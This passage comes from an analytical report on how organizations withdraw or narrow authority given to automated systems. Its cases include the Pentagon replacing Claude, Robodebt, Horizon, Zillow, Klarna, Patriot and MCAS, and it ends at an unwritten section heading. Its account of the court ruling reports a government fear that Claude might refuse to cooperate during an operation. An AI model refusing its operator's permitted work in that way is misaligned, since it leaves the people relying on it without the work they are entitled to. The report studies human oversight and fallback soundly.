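Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin (2026) temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, but her order did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products or prevent it from moving to other suppliers. In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to pause the designation under the second statute. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude during the litigation.

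Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, the day the six months ran out. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and denied it due process, and she permanently blocked the first designation. She again left the department free to choose a different vendor by lawful means, according to MeriTalk.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges read this statute as requiring no hostile intent. They agreed that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after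 deployment, but the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. A win for Anthropic could make it easier for military contractors to use Claude again. It would not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude, because the dispute was about how the government had excluded and punished the company, not whether a customer may change supplier.

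### A change of supplier

If its announcement was accurate, the Pentagon removed an AI supplier from its systems in 220 days, during a war and against the wishes of many users. This is good evidence that a determined customer can stop using a model it has built into important work. It counts against the strongest version of the worry about dependence, that an organization can't stop at all.

The Pentagon was an unusually powerful customer, though, with a presidential order, a very large budget and several AI companies competing for its business. By 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. A company whose managers disagreed about leaving and who had to fund the move from their normal budget would probably take longer or give up.

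Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. The defence contractor Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from the same order because it did not depend on any one supplier of language models. Its statement was also meant to reassure customers and investors, but a company that already uses several models has less to build and approve when it drops one.

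The case is much weaker evidence about whether work can be returned to people, because most of the work went to other models. Sankar said the department now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He also said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person using AI can now do it in four hours. If so, returning this work to people would probably require many more staff and much more time.

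At 40 hours a week, that is 4,000 hours of work reduced to four. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and his figure does not show whether the faster plans are as good. But even if he exaggerated the saving tenfold, the military would need about 100 times as many planning hours to keep the same pace without AI. Switching from Claude to ChatGPT avoids that extra work, so the removal did not test whether the Pentagon could take it on.

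Some officials were encouraging more use of AI while the Pentagon was removing Claude. One told Vincent in September that staff could not bring work into the official's office unless they had run it through AI at least once.

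## Why governments have cancelled decision algorithms

The Pentagon dropped Claude after a dispute over contract terms, and other models took over most of the work. Governments have also withdrawn automated systems for harming people or not working, and in some cases staff went back to making the decisions themselves. Some of the systems used machine learning and others followed hand-written rules. Agencies let both kinds decide questions that officials used to decide, such as whether a claimant had committed fraud.

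### Two collections of cases

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, identified 61 automated decision systems that had been paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. They asked experts in different countries for examples, searched news reports and government documents, and examined 12 cases in depth. More than half of the 61 systems were in policing and justice, and 12 others were used to detect fraud in welfare and benefits.

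Only 31 of these systems had been in regular use. Another 12 ended during development or after a pilot. The remaining 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition, that apparently came before the agency had used the technology. A system that nobody relies on is easy to cancel, so about half the sample has little bearing on whether governments can withdraw authority they have already delegated.

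Doubts within government about whether a system worked contributed to 31 of the 61 cancellations. Criticism or protest from civil society contributed to 26, critical press coverage to 24 and legal action to 19. Many cancellations involved several of these factors. Only ten of the 19 legal actions were legal challenges, eight of which had succeeded. The other nine were bans passed by city councils.

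Of the 31 systems in use, 18 ended after a government review or a legal challenge. That suggests the officials running a system often needed pressure from others to end it.

Most of the systems were also fairly young when they were cancelled. Based on the dates Redden and colleagues give for their 12 in-depth cases, the systems that were put into use typically lasted two to seven years. The oldest was PredPol, which the Los Angeles police used from 2009 to 2020 to predict crime. Officers can patrol without predictions, so PredPol may not have been hard to give up, even after 11 years.

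*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 algorithms that critics wanted companies or governments to abandon. Of these, 24 had been abandoned and 16 were still in use, so the researchers could compare successful campaigns with unsuccessful ones. They built a timeline of each case from public sources. Typically, people discovered the algorithm or its harms, gathered and publicized evidence, and argued with the algorithm's owner, who decided whether to repair it, abandon it or leave it unchanged. These steps could repeat or happen in a different order.

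Johnson and colleagues found that people abandoned stand-alone products such as chatbots much more easily than algorithms built into important bureaucratic decisions. Removing an embedded algorithm can have a "domino effect" because other procedures depend on its output. Algorithms in consumer products were also abandoned faster than those that organizations used on people who might not know about them.

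Including the 16 systems that survived makes this sample better than one of only cancelled systems, but it is still skewed, because each case needed a campaign and enough public documents to reconstruct what happened. Both studies would probably miss a system that officials privately wanted to drop but kept because they had no other way to do the work.

Johnson and colleagues also count an algorithm as abandoned if at least one customer dropped it. Cities such as Palo Alto ended their PredPol contracts while dozens of others still had one. Few owners explained their decisions publicly, so the recorded reasons may not be the real ones.

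### Exam grades and child welfare calls

A-levels are school-leaving exams that British universities use to choose students. UK exam boards once issued A-level grades that an algorithm had adjusted to make them comparable. After students organized protests, the boards withdrew all of the algorithm's grades and issued revised ones based on teachers' unadjusted assessments.

The boards were able to remove the algorithm because teachers could supply a grade for every student. Removing it took away only an adjustment, so nobody had to rebuild a way of grading. The new grades may have been less consistent between schools, but universities and students could use them.

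The exam boards also undid the algorithm's past decisions, but Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who abandoned an algorithm already in use let its earlier decisions stand. As far as they could tell, nobody went back to the job applications that one algorithm had rejected or the child welfare investigations that another had helped to close. An organization can therefore withdraw a system's authority and still leave its past decisions in effect.

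In 2022, under public pressure, Oregon's Department of Human Services decided to stop using an algorithm that predicted the risk of child maltreatment to help screen calls. The department had piloted it for four years. The decision came two weeks after the Associated Press published a critical story and US Senator Ron Wyden began asking about racial bias. Social workers can override tools of this type. If that was true in Oregon, the people who would have to screen calls without the algorithm were already doing that job.

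### Robodebt and MiDAS

Australia's Robodebt was an automated system that matched data to find people who had apparently been overpaid benefits and told them to repay the money. Thousands of the notices were wrong, and recipients had to prove the error themselves. Redden and colleagues describe people losing their housing and falling ill as debt collectors pursued them for money they did not owe.

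Legal challenges stopped Robodebt after nearly four years. Government reviews, press coverage and a campaign called Not My Debt had already drawn attention to the harm.

Dependence doesn't easily explain the delay in ending Robodebt. The agency could have stopped sending automated debt notices and continued to pay benefits, and its staff could still have investigated the most suspicious cases. It would probably have recovered less money, and might have had to admit that it had collected some debts unlawfully or by mistake. Those are reasons for officials not to want to stop, but they don't show that stopping would have been difficult. Robodebt is therefore evidence that organizations don't always withdraw authority when they have good reason to, but not that they become unable to withdraw it.

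From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a similar system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to accuse people of fraud automatically. Many of the accusations were false. Some of the accused went bankrupt or lost their homes. As in Australia, they had to prove their innocence.

Redden and colleagues attribute the end of the automated assessments to federal government pressure, a federal lawsuit, and a 2017 state law that required fraud detection to be done by people. The law may have made permanent a change the agency had already begun.

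People took back the task of deciding who had committed fraud, which makes MiDAS one of the clearer cases of reversion, but conditions were favourable. The automated assessments had lasted only about two years, so the agency probably still employed people who remembered how to assess fraud without them. The state law also stopped the agency from handing the task back to software when attention moved elsewhere, which an ordinary decision by managers would not have done.

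### Arkansas: a court order before a fallback

Arkansas used an algorithm called RUGS to decide how many hours of home care to give disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. Many people lost hours. One of them wrote to ask the state to turn RUGS off and go back to assessments by people. Nobody could tell that person why the algorithm had cut their care. State officials resisted, and getting rid of RUGS took three years. By then a state court had ruled against it.

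According to Johnson and colleagues, officials then scrambled to develop a new way to allocate care, including training people to do the assessments. People had assessed care needs before RUGS, but the state evidently could not simply call them back. This looks like a small version of what happened at the Finnish accounting firm AccComp, where the work had to return to people before anyone had prepared them for it. Arkansas, however, had years of litigation as a warning. Officials defending a system in court may be reluctant to plan for losing it, since a plan could look like an admission that they expect to lose.

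All the cases in the study that ended through the courts or an enforcement agency took significantly longer than the rest, often several years. They were also expensive. After an algorithm cut home care for people in Idaho, their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on expert advice before they secured a settlement. New laws banning a type of algorithm took much less time and money, although some of the bans covered systems that were not yet in use.

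### Horizon: proved faulty and still running

The UK's Post Office runs its tills and keeps its branch accounts on Horizon, software supplied by Fujitsu that it began installing in 1999. In practice, Horizon's figures determined whether money was missing from a branch, although the software had no formal power to decide anything. The subpostmaster who ran the branch had to answer for any shortfall.

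Many of the shortfalls did not exist. The Independent's *Post Office extends deal to use scandal-hit Horizon software* reports that courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015. A group of subpostmasters sued the Post Office, which spent £100 million defending itself, according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses as it sits on Post Office scandal*. In 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon contained "bugs, errors and defects" and that there was a material risk they had caused shortfalls in branch accounts.

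The Post Office still uses Horizon, in later versions. Its contract with Fujitsu now runs until 31 March 2027, more than seven years after the ruling.

*1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), an official Post Office notice, explains why the Post Office extended its Horizon contract. Horizon combines five systems, covering financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail. It is written in now-outdated versions of programming languages, and its parts are so closely connected that any change is difficult. No product on the market would meet the Post Office's needs without significant development. Changing contractor at short notice would also disrupt services, make it hard to move data, and risk losing know-how.

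These reasons are plausible, but the Post Office had a motive to stress them. It was extending the contract without inviting other bids, under a rule that required it to show that it could not feasibly change contractors for technical or economic reasons. It wrote in the notice that it would not be possible to "simply hand this system over to another supplier". Yet it was already looking for another supplier to run Horizon, and has since hired one. It did not have enough time to complete the handover before the contract expired.

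The Post Office caused some of that shortage of time itself. TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* reports that it first tried to build a replacement, New Branch IT, and abandoned it about four years after announcing the plan. Costs had soared and the project had proved too complex. Meanwhile, it kept extending Fujitsu's contract. A government spokesperson quoted in The London Economic's *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year* blamed past under-investment for Horizon's continued use.

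By late August 2026 the Post Office had signed up all the suppliers for its second attempt to replace Horizon. The consultancy Accenture is to take over the daily running of Horizon from Fujitsu and develop the back end of the new system. OneView Commerce (2026), an American software company, announced a £141 million contract to supply the part staff use at the counter.

Branches will get the new system in phases, but Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme* gives no end date for Horizon and says the organization is still working out timelines. According to the extension notice, Fujitsu might be needed for another six to 12 months after March 2027. The service contract, as originally advertised, could be extended to June 2033 to make sure the main changes were finished.

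The Post Office is replacing Horizon with other software. With over 11,500 branches, it could hardly go back to keeping its accounts by hand. Returning to some of the software that branches used before Horizon would be no better, since the government has paid over £9 million in compensation to people harmed by one such program, Capture. In October 2026 the government announced an independent investigation into software that predated Horizon.

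The Post Office could have stopped most of the harm without replacing Horizon. It could have narrowed the software's authority by still using it to sell stamps and handle bank deposits, but refusing to treat an unexplained shortfall as proof that a subpostmaster owed money. The wrongful convictions apparently stopped after 2015, although the Post Office kept using the software. An organization that cannot remove a system for years may still be able to stop relying on it for its most dangerous decisions.

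By 30 September 2026, about £1.73 billion in compensation had gone to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. That is over three times the £492 million the Post Office planned to spend on the new suppliers. But replacing Horizon early might not have saved this money. A new system would have had errors too, and if the Post Office had trusted its figures just as much, it might have prosecuted people because of those errors.

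Most of the compensation also pays for past harm, so it helps little in deciding what to do now. Because taxpayers have funded it, the Post Office did not bear the full cost of trusting the software.

### What separates the quick withdrawals from the slow ones

How quick a withdrawal looks depends on when one starts counting. Oregon stopped using its algorithm two weeks after the critical news story but four years after the pilot began. Redden and colleagues suggest asking how long a system remained in place after people raised concerns. That interval measures an organization's willingness to act better than the system's total lifetime does, because an organization can't respond to a harm it doesn't know about.

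| System | What the organization needed in order to stop | Main pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-level grading | Teachers' assessments | Student protests | Boards revised all the grades |
| Oregon call screening | Staff to screen calls unaided | A news story and a senator's questions | Stopped two weeks after the story |
| Robodebt | Very little | Legal challenges | Stopped after nearly four years |
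| MiDAS fraud findings | Staff to assess suspected fraud | Federal pressure, a lawsuit, a state law | Staff took over the assessments |
| RUGS in Arkansas | Trained assessors | A state court | Stopped three years after a plea to end it |
| Horizon | New software for every branch | The 2019 ruling and public outrage | Still in use |

These well-known cases differ in too many ways to show what causes a quick withdrawal, but they help rule out simple explanations. A ready substitute made the exam algorithm easier to drop, and Horizon has stayed in use because it lacks one. But having an alternative is not enough, since Robodebt needed hardly any substitute and still lasted for years.

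The A-level students could recognize one another and had the same complaint, which probably helped them. People with a false debt or fraud notice each had to contest their own case, often while short of money, and many could not have known that a faulty system was sending the same notice to thousands of others. This fits the finding that algorithms last longer when the people they affect are unaware of them. The subpostmasters did organize, and won, but Horizon stayed in use. Organized victims can make an organization want to drop a system, but it still needs a working replacement, which they can't provide.

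A court can order an agency to stop using an algorithm, as in Arkansas, or establish that a system was at fault, as with Horizon, but its ruling doesn't provide a replacement. Assessors still have to be trained, and Post Office branches still need tills. A court may also hesitate to order an immediate stop if the service is essential, although none of these cases tested that.

Once an organization has decided to stop using a system, its ability to do so therefore seems to depend mostly on whether the service can run without it. The exam algorithm adjusted grades that teachers could provide, and MiDAS's fraud findings could be removed without ending unemployment benefits, but Horizon carried out the transactions themselves. An AI system that advises staff on individual cases is closer to Oregon's algorithm, while one that handles a case from application to payment would be closer to Horizon,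 even if it were new and written in a modern programming language.

Contracts can also bind a government service to an automated system. Indiana hired a company to automate its welfare system, and thousands of people were denied food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits. The company expected the state to honour the contract even though the system did not work as promised. The two sides sued each other, and the litigation was long and expensive.

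## Why companies have abandoned automated decisions or rehired staff

Companies can withdraw some systems more easily than welfare agencies can, because a company can often stop offering a service altogether, while an agency that gives up an algorithm still has to pay benefits.

News reports about companies retreating from AI tend to mix up several events. A company may cancel a project before anyone uses it, remove a system that is already making decisions, or reverse a staff cut while the AI keeps running. Cancelling an unused project withdraws no authority, and a company that rehires staff may not have taken any work away from its AI.

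### Cancelled projects and removed systems

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) started with a public database of AI incidents and controversies, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. In 91 of these, an organization had abandoned an AI system, 77 times after deployment. Ethical concerns, most often about bias or privacy, contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions.

They also surveyed 28 people who commission, build or monitor AI systems, and the results were very different. Respondents described 12 abandoned systems, at least nine of which were never deployed. Development problems, such as unsuitable data or poor performance, contributed to 11 of the 12 decisions to abandon a system, and ethical concerns contributed to only three.

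The contrast probably reflects how the cases came to light, since a biased system may make the news but a project that managers cancel over poor data usually won't. The database therefore exaggerates how often ethics is the reason for abandoning a system. The survey is too small to correct this, and its respondents were volunteers from professional networks. Some of the smaller database counts also differ between the paper's text and its tables.

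Chappidi and Singh found 143 database entries that mentioned something like a suspension or removal, but excluded 52 of them. Some did not involve AI, and in many others the organization had not really given up the system. For example, Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh, and HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants but kept the software.

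Many of the surveyed practitioners expected their organizations to return to abandoned projects, and three said it was cheaper or easier to have someone else build the system. A company's announcement that it has suspended an AI system is therefore weak evidence that the company will do without one.

### Zillow Offers: closing the whole business

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States and is known for the Zestimate, an automated estimate of a home's value. In 2018 it began buying houses to renovate and resell, a business it called Zillow Offers. According to a court order in papers that Zillow (2026) filed with the US Supreme Court, the company originally set its offers using an algorithm and input from specialist pricing analysts.

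To make an offer on a house, Zillow had to predict its sale price three to six months later. On an earnings call in November, Zillow (2021) told investors it had aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even. On a $400,000 house, that would be a gain or loss of up to $8,000.

In the second quarter of 2021, Zillow made 5.76% on the houses it sold, or about $23,000 on a $400,000 house, because prices were rising faster than it had forecast. It decided to buy more houses, but prices rose much more slowly in the second half of the year, and Zillow found it had paid too much. For the fourth quarter, it expected to lose 5% to 7%, or $20,000 to $28,000 on a $400,000 house.

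Zillow was also buying homes much faster than it could sell them. It bought 9,680 in the third quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). An algorithm's errors about the condition of individual houses tend to average out over thousands of purchases, but errors about where the whole market is heading don't. About 90% of serious sellers turned Zillow down, and owners whose homes it had overvalued had the most reason to accept.

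Human decisions may have caused part of the loss. Investors suing Zillow allege that its managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% to catch up with competitors, in a programme called Project Ketchup. They also allege that Zillow cut contractors' pay and that the contractors then took on less work, so unsold houses piled up.

No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that the trial is set for September 2027. Zillow argued on appeal that it had not revealed the manual increases until later in November 2021, which suggests it accepts that there were some. If managers raised the offers by up to 7%, Zillow Offers is a poor example of a company trusting an algorithm too much.

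Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, records $407.9 million in write-downs on houses worth less than Zillow had spent on them. The division that contained Zillow Offers lost $881.5 million before tax. Fortune (2022) pointed out that these losses came during one of the hottest housing markets in the country's history.

Zillow (2021) announced on 2 November that it would close Zillow Offers. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the company could have adjusted its models and continued. He thought it could solve the forecasting problems in most markets. But the business needed to be far bigger to make a consistent profit, and at ten or twenty times the size, another bad forecast could have endangered the whole company.

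No regulator or court forced Zillow to stop buying homes. Zillow was losing its own money, whereas Robodebt's errors mainly hurt the people who received false debt notices. That probably helps explain why Zillow acted within months and the Australian government took years.

Zillow could close its home-buying business because few people needed it to continue. Homeowners could sell through an estate agent, and Zillow's advertising and software division, which made $544.6 million before tax that year, did not depend on buying houses. Closing the business also meant that Zillow didn't have to train anyone to price houses by hand, so restoring manual pricing cost it almost nothing.

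Zillow expected to spend $175 million to $230 million on closing its home-buying business, including severance pay and cancelled contracts, in addition to its losses on houses. It also had to complete purchases it had already agreed to. According to Zillow's letter to shareholders (2023), the company cut about 2,000 of its 8,000 employees and took until the end of 2022 to get rid of its last 10,000 homes.

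Zillow's mortgage arm also depended on Zillow Offers, whose leads produced about 70% of its home-purchase loans, the company's finance chief said on the earnings call. He expected mortgage revenue to fall from $70 million to around $50 million in the next quarter, partly because Zillow Offers was closing.

Zillow still publishes its automated valuations, called Zestimates, but no longer buys houses based on its forecasts. In February 2023 it began offering homeowners a way to compare selling options with Opendoor, a rival home-buying company, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Focused On The Future As It Reports Q4, Year-End Losses* (2023). Zillow's customers could again consider a quick sale, but Opendoor would carry the financial risk.

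### Klarna: hiring people without removing the AI

Klarna is a Swedish payments company that lets shoppers pay in instalments. In early 2024 it gave much of its customer service to an AI assistant that runs on OpenAI's models. The assistant handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, according to 10minhotel's *Klarna changes its AI tune and again recruits humans for customer service*. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, a claim Fortune (2024) repeated that December. Finextra reports that the company also let its workforce shrink from 5,000 to 3,800 by not replacing people who left.

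In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. Chappidi and Singh cite Klarna as a company that backtracked on its AI-first policy.

Klarna's actual change was more modest. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna was testing a small workforce of remote agents who could log in much as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna already used through outsourcing companies, so they would mostly take work from other people rather than from the AI. A spokesperson told Fortune that, apart from these freelancers, Klarna was still not replacing employees who left. The reports do not give the number of agents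 it hired.

Klarna's AI assistant seems to have done more work after the company's supposed retreat than before it. 10minhotel's article, a repost of a news story, says the assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries in 2025. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026 Klarna put the assistant's output at that of more than 850 full-time agents, up from 700. Both are second-hand reports of Klarna's claims about its own product.

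Klarna's assistant handled two-thirds of inquiries but a smaller share of the work, because people presumably handled the longer and harder cases. If "a few thousand" outsourced agents means 3,000 (a guess), all working full time, an assistant that replaces 700 agents would be doing about a fifth of the work. Klarna therefore still had a large human workforce to fall back on, although other companies employed it, and could offer customers a person without rebuilding a lost skill.

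### Commonwealth Bank: a job cut reversed within weeks

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, an AI system that answers simple queries by phone. The Finance Sector Union was contesting 90 job cuts, including these 45, according to Broker Daily's *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (2025).

Commonwealth Bank of Australia said the voice bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The union disputed this, saying call volumes were rising, and took the bank to the workplace relations tribunal, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*.

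Even if the bank's figure was right, it hardly justified the cut. Working 37.5 hours each, 45 full-time employees work about 1,700 hours a week, so each of the 2,000 calls would have had to take about 50 minutes to fill their time. That is very long for a simple query. Breaks, training and other duties would account for some of that time, and the bank may have had other reasons for the cut.

In August the bank reversed its decision. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, it admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologized to the 45 employees and let them choose whether to stay in their roles, move to another job at the bank, or leave. The bank did not say how many stayed.

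The bank's admission was about jobs, and it did not announce plans to remove the voice bot or give it fewer calls. The reports don't include the share of calls the bot handles. The staff had apparently not left yet, so the bank could reverse the cut without recruiting or training anyone. If it had found its mistake a year later, some of them would probably have taken other jobs. The union's challenge therefore helped the bank keep its staff as a fallback, although it did not reduce the AI's authority.

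### Reversion, narrowing or neither

| Company | What it delegated | What it changed | What the AI did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow | Much of the pricing of houses it bought | Closed the home-buying business | Still estimated home values for the public |
| Klarna | About two-thirds of customer service chats | Recruited freelance agents and promised access to a person | Reportedly handled about the same share |
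| Commonwealth Bank | Simple phone queries | Cancelled 45 job cuts | Apparently carried on as before |

None of these companies is a clear case of reversion. Zillow stopped doing the work altogether, so nobody had to take it back. Klarna is at most a mild case of narrowing, because customers can now insist on a person instead of accepting the AI's answer. Commonwealth Bank kept staff it had planned to cut, but that is not the same as returning the AI's work to them.

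Surveys about whether companies regret or have reversed AI-related job cuts don't show whether those companies took work back from AI. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank could both answer yes, although neither seems to have taken much work away from its AI. To measure withdrawal, researchers would also have to ask what the AI stopped doing and how long people had been away from the work. Who pays for the survey also matters, because a company that sells staffing services or workforce software can profit from reports that employers cut too deeply.

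### Failures that companies never notice

Zillow discovered its mistake quickly because it could compare its forecast for each house it bought with the price the house later sold for. Most automated decisions don't get such a clear test. An employer whose software rejects a good applicant will probably never learn how well that person would have done the job.

Customer service is similar, because customers who give up on a chatbot may not complain. According to 10minhotel, Klarna reported a 25% drop in repeat issues after it introduced its AI assistant. That could mean the assistant was solving more problems the first time, or that more customers had stopped trying, so a company that looked only at this figure could miss a failure.

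A company can't abandon a system for failing if nobody measures the failure. The known cases are therefore biased towards failures that were expensive, embarrassing or easy to measure. Companies can also keep quiet about failures they do notice.

Chappidi and Singh's survey uncovered a few of these hidden cases. Respondents described five systems that they thought their organizations should have abandoned but had continued to develop. One respondent had warned that a system for extracting details from leases might make up false information, but the client wanted an AI solution. A survey of staff can reveal only the failures that they have noticed and are willing to report.

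## Reducing a system's authority without removing it: weapons, aircraft, ships and AI agents

Klarna narrowed its AI assistant's authority only slightly, if at all. Armed forces and aircraft makers have cut the authority of automated systems much further, usually after people died. They did this by changing a system's operating mode, limiting what it can do, requiring a person's approval, and bringing back physical controls. AI developers have recently begun to restrict their own agents.

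### Patriot: who must act before a missile is fired

Patriot is a US Army system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with the system, explains in *Patriot Wars* that the automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence a decision to fire.

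The Army at first restricted this authority. When it fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that units should not use the automatic mode. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which left too little time for people to manage each step, so crews switched to automatic. The Army came out of the war very confident in Patriot, kept using the automatic mode, and reduced its crews' training and experience.

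During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired on nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

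Commanders tried to narrow Patriot's authority after it shot down the Tornado. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit the F/A-18. Standby had stopped the system from firing without changing its authority to fire, and the officer did not know, or forgot, that making the launchers ready would let it fire automatically.

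The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, then took away all their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Each shot needed Air Force approval, which often takes too long to stop a ballistic missile. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop.

The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly before the system engages a target. Hawley's 2011 Armed Forces Journal article *Not by widgets alone* describes it as a step back from full automation. It gives commanders the second look they had wanted from standby, without standby's drawbacks.

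A rule that allowed automatic fire only against missiles and required approval for aircraft would have saved neither the Tornado nor the F/A-18, because it would have relied on the same classification that went wrong. Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and it fired at the F/A-18 because of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An organization that limits an AI system to low-risk cases has the same problem if the system itself judges the risk. DWP could avoid it by confining its fraud model to the largest advances, since it knows the amount of each request without using the model.

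### Supervision by people who lack the skill

Requiring approval helps only if the person giving it can tell a good decision from a bad one. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded in a briefing that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied. The Army was handing decisions back to people who had lost part of the ability to make them, much as airline pilots had lost track of their position without the navigation computer.

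After 2003 the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, and taught trainees how to question its classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 kept occurring in tests of later software, particularly when events did not follow the script. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever mode it is in.

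Hawley was partly defending his own proposals, since his team had designed a new style of training that the Army mostly did not adopt. But others agreed with much of his diagnosis. The Army's own board of inquiry criticized the existing training for emphasizing rote drills over critical thinking, and the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

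Better training may not be enough either. Hawley argues that people are very poor at watching a system for hours and then stepping in at the right moment, and that expecting them to do so reliably is often unreasonable. He still accepts that defending against a large missile attack requires a high level of automation, because operators approving every shot could be overwhelmed.

### MCAS: limiting what the software can do

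Boeing dealt with a similar problem by limiting the software itself. The engines on its 737 MAX airliner are larger and sit further forward than on the previous model, so the control column would feel lighter than regulations allow as the plane approaches a stall. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail.

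A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), an automatic system called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor, which measured the plane's angle to the oncoming air. Pilots could raise the nose with a switch on the controls, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later. These movements could add up until the pilots were unable to counter them with the control column alone.

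Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure if the stabilizer moved when it shouldn't. The FAA meant this as an interim step and told Boeing to work on the software. In the four months before the second crash, MCAS kept all its authority, and safety depended on pilots recognizing the fault and reacting in time.

The FAA grounded the plane on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order on 18 November 2020, 616 days later. By then Boeing had redesigned MCAS:

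| Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|
| Acted on one sensor | Compares two sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Could act repeatedly during one event | Acts once, and cannot act again until the plane has returned to a low angle |
| Moved the stabilizer a fixed amount each time, wherever it already was | Stops while pilots can still control the plane with the column alone |

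The FAA also required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew performed an emergency procedure. The Army had responded to Patriot's errors by giving people more control, whereas Boeing and the FAA assumed that people might respond too late and limited the software so that its errors would be survivable. Such limits suit decisions that people have too little time to check. They are harder to apply to Patriot, because a single missile can destroy an aircraft.

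According to the FAA, Boeing kept MCAS because the 737 MAX would not meet the agency's regulations without it. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* says that the plane can fly without MCAS. Both can be right, because the regulations concern how the controls feel in conditions that airliners rarely enter. Boeing needed MCAS to get the plane certified, but it could let the software switch off in flight whenever the sensors disagreed. A deployer can copy this design if its work can continue for a while without the system, even if it could not drop the system permanently.

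Narrowing the system's authority was slow and laborious, however. More than 40 FAA staff worked full-time on the review, which took over 60,000 hours. Boeing revised or added eight crew procedures, and US airline pilots had to complete special training before flying the plane. Regulators elsewhere made their own decisions, and EASA did not set out European conditions for the plane's return until January 2021, in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report*. Airlines could use other aircraft in the meantime, but an organization with only one system might have to stop work while engineers redesigned it.

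### The Navy's throttles and sextants

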